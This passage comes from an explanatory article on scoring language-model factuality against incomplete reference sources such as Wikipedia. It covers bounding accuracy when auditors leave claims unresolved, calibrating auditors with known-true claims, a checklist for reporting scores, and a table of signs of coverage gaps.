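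Some claims will remain unresolved however long people search. Counting them as false would repeat the checker's mistake, and dropping them would assume that they are true as often as the rest. It is safer to calculate the score both ways.

In the example, auditors found 95 of 150 unsupported claims true, and the calculation treated the other 55 as false. Suppose they had found evidence against only 25 of those 55 and no evidence either way on the other 30. Then $t$ would lie between 95/150 and 125/150, and the model's accuracy between 84% and 92%, before allowing for sampling error. A larger sample would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the auditors' sources.

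An evaluator can narrow the range by testing the auditors. If the evaluator adds 40 obscure claims known to be true from, say, a museum's records, and the auditors confirm 36, they probably miss about 10% of true claims of that kind. The 95 confirmed claims would then imply about 106 true ones, and the estimated accuracy would be 87%. The test claims must be as hard to verify as the model's own, or the evaluator will underestimate how many true claims the auditors miss.

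Even without an audit, the supported and refuted shares set lower and upper limits on accuracy. If the labels are right, accuracy is between 68% and 99% for the GPT-5-mini articles that Saeed and Razniewski checked against Wikipedia.

### What to report

Fiedler and Arawjo both provide checklists for scores that rely on an automatic judge, and coverage gaps add several items. A published factuality score should state:

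- the source and its date, and how many subjects the evaluators removed because they had no usable page
- the judge's exact version and prompt, and how well it separates refuted from insufficient claims
- the supported, refuted and insufficient shares for each topic, level of popularity and language
- the share of prompts the model declined and the average number of claims per answer, which Min and colleagues recommend
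- how many claims people audited in each group, how the evaluators chose them, which sources the auditors used and how many claims stayed open
- the confirmation and false acceptance rates, with intervals, and whether they come from the same model
- the score before and after correction, the method and the interval

If the rates are poor or differ between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the correction with the most favourable result.

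Many scores are published without most of this information, but readers can still look for signs of a coverage problem. Each sign in the table could also have another cause.

| Sign | Example | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Many insufficient claims and few refuted ones | GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia articles, 30.5% and 1.2% | Invented details that no source contradicts |
| A wider source raises the score of the same answers | GPT-4's Bengali biographies, from 53% to 88% with web search | More false claims accepted |
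| A stronger judge raises the score with the same pages | The same biographies, from 53% to 92% | The weaker judge misread the pages |
| Every model scores low on the same subjects | Three models on rare rivers, 25% to 50% | The subjects are hard for all of them |

Evaluators can also run a trusted human-written text through the same checker. If nearly everything in the text is true, its supported share is a rough estimate of $c$. For example, if entries from a national biographical dictionary score only 65% against Wikipedia, a model that scores 60% on the same people may be making few errors. The comparison works best when the entries contain the same kinds of claims as the model's answers, because a dictionary may cover only major posts and dates, which Wikipedia is more likely to include.
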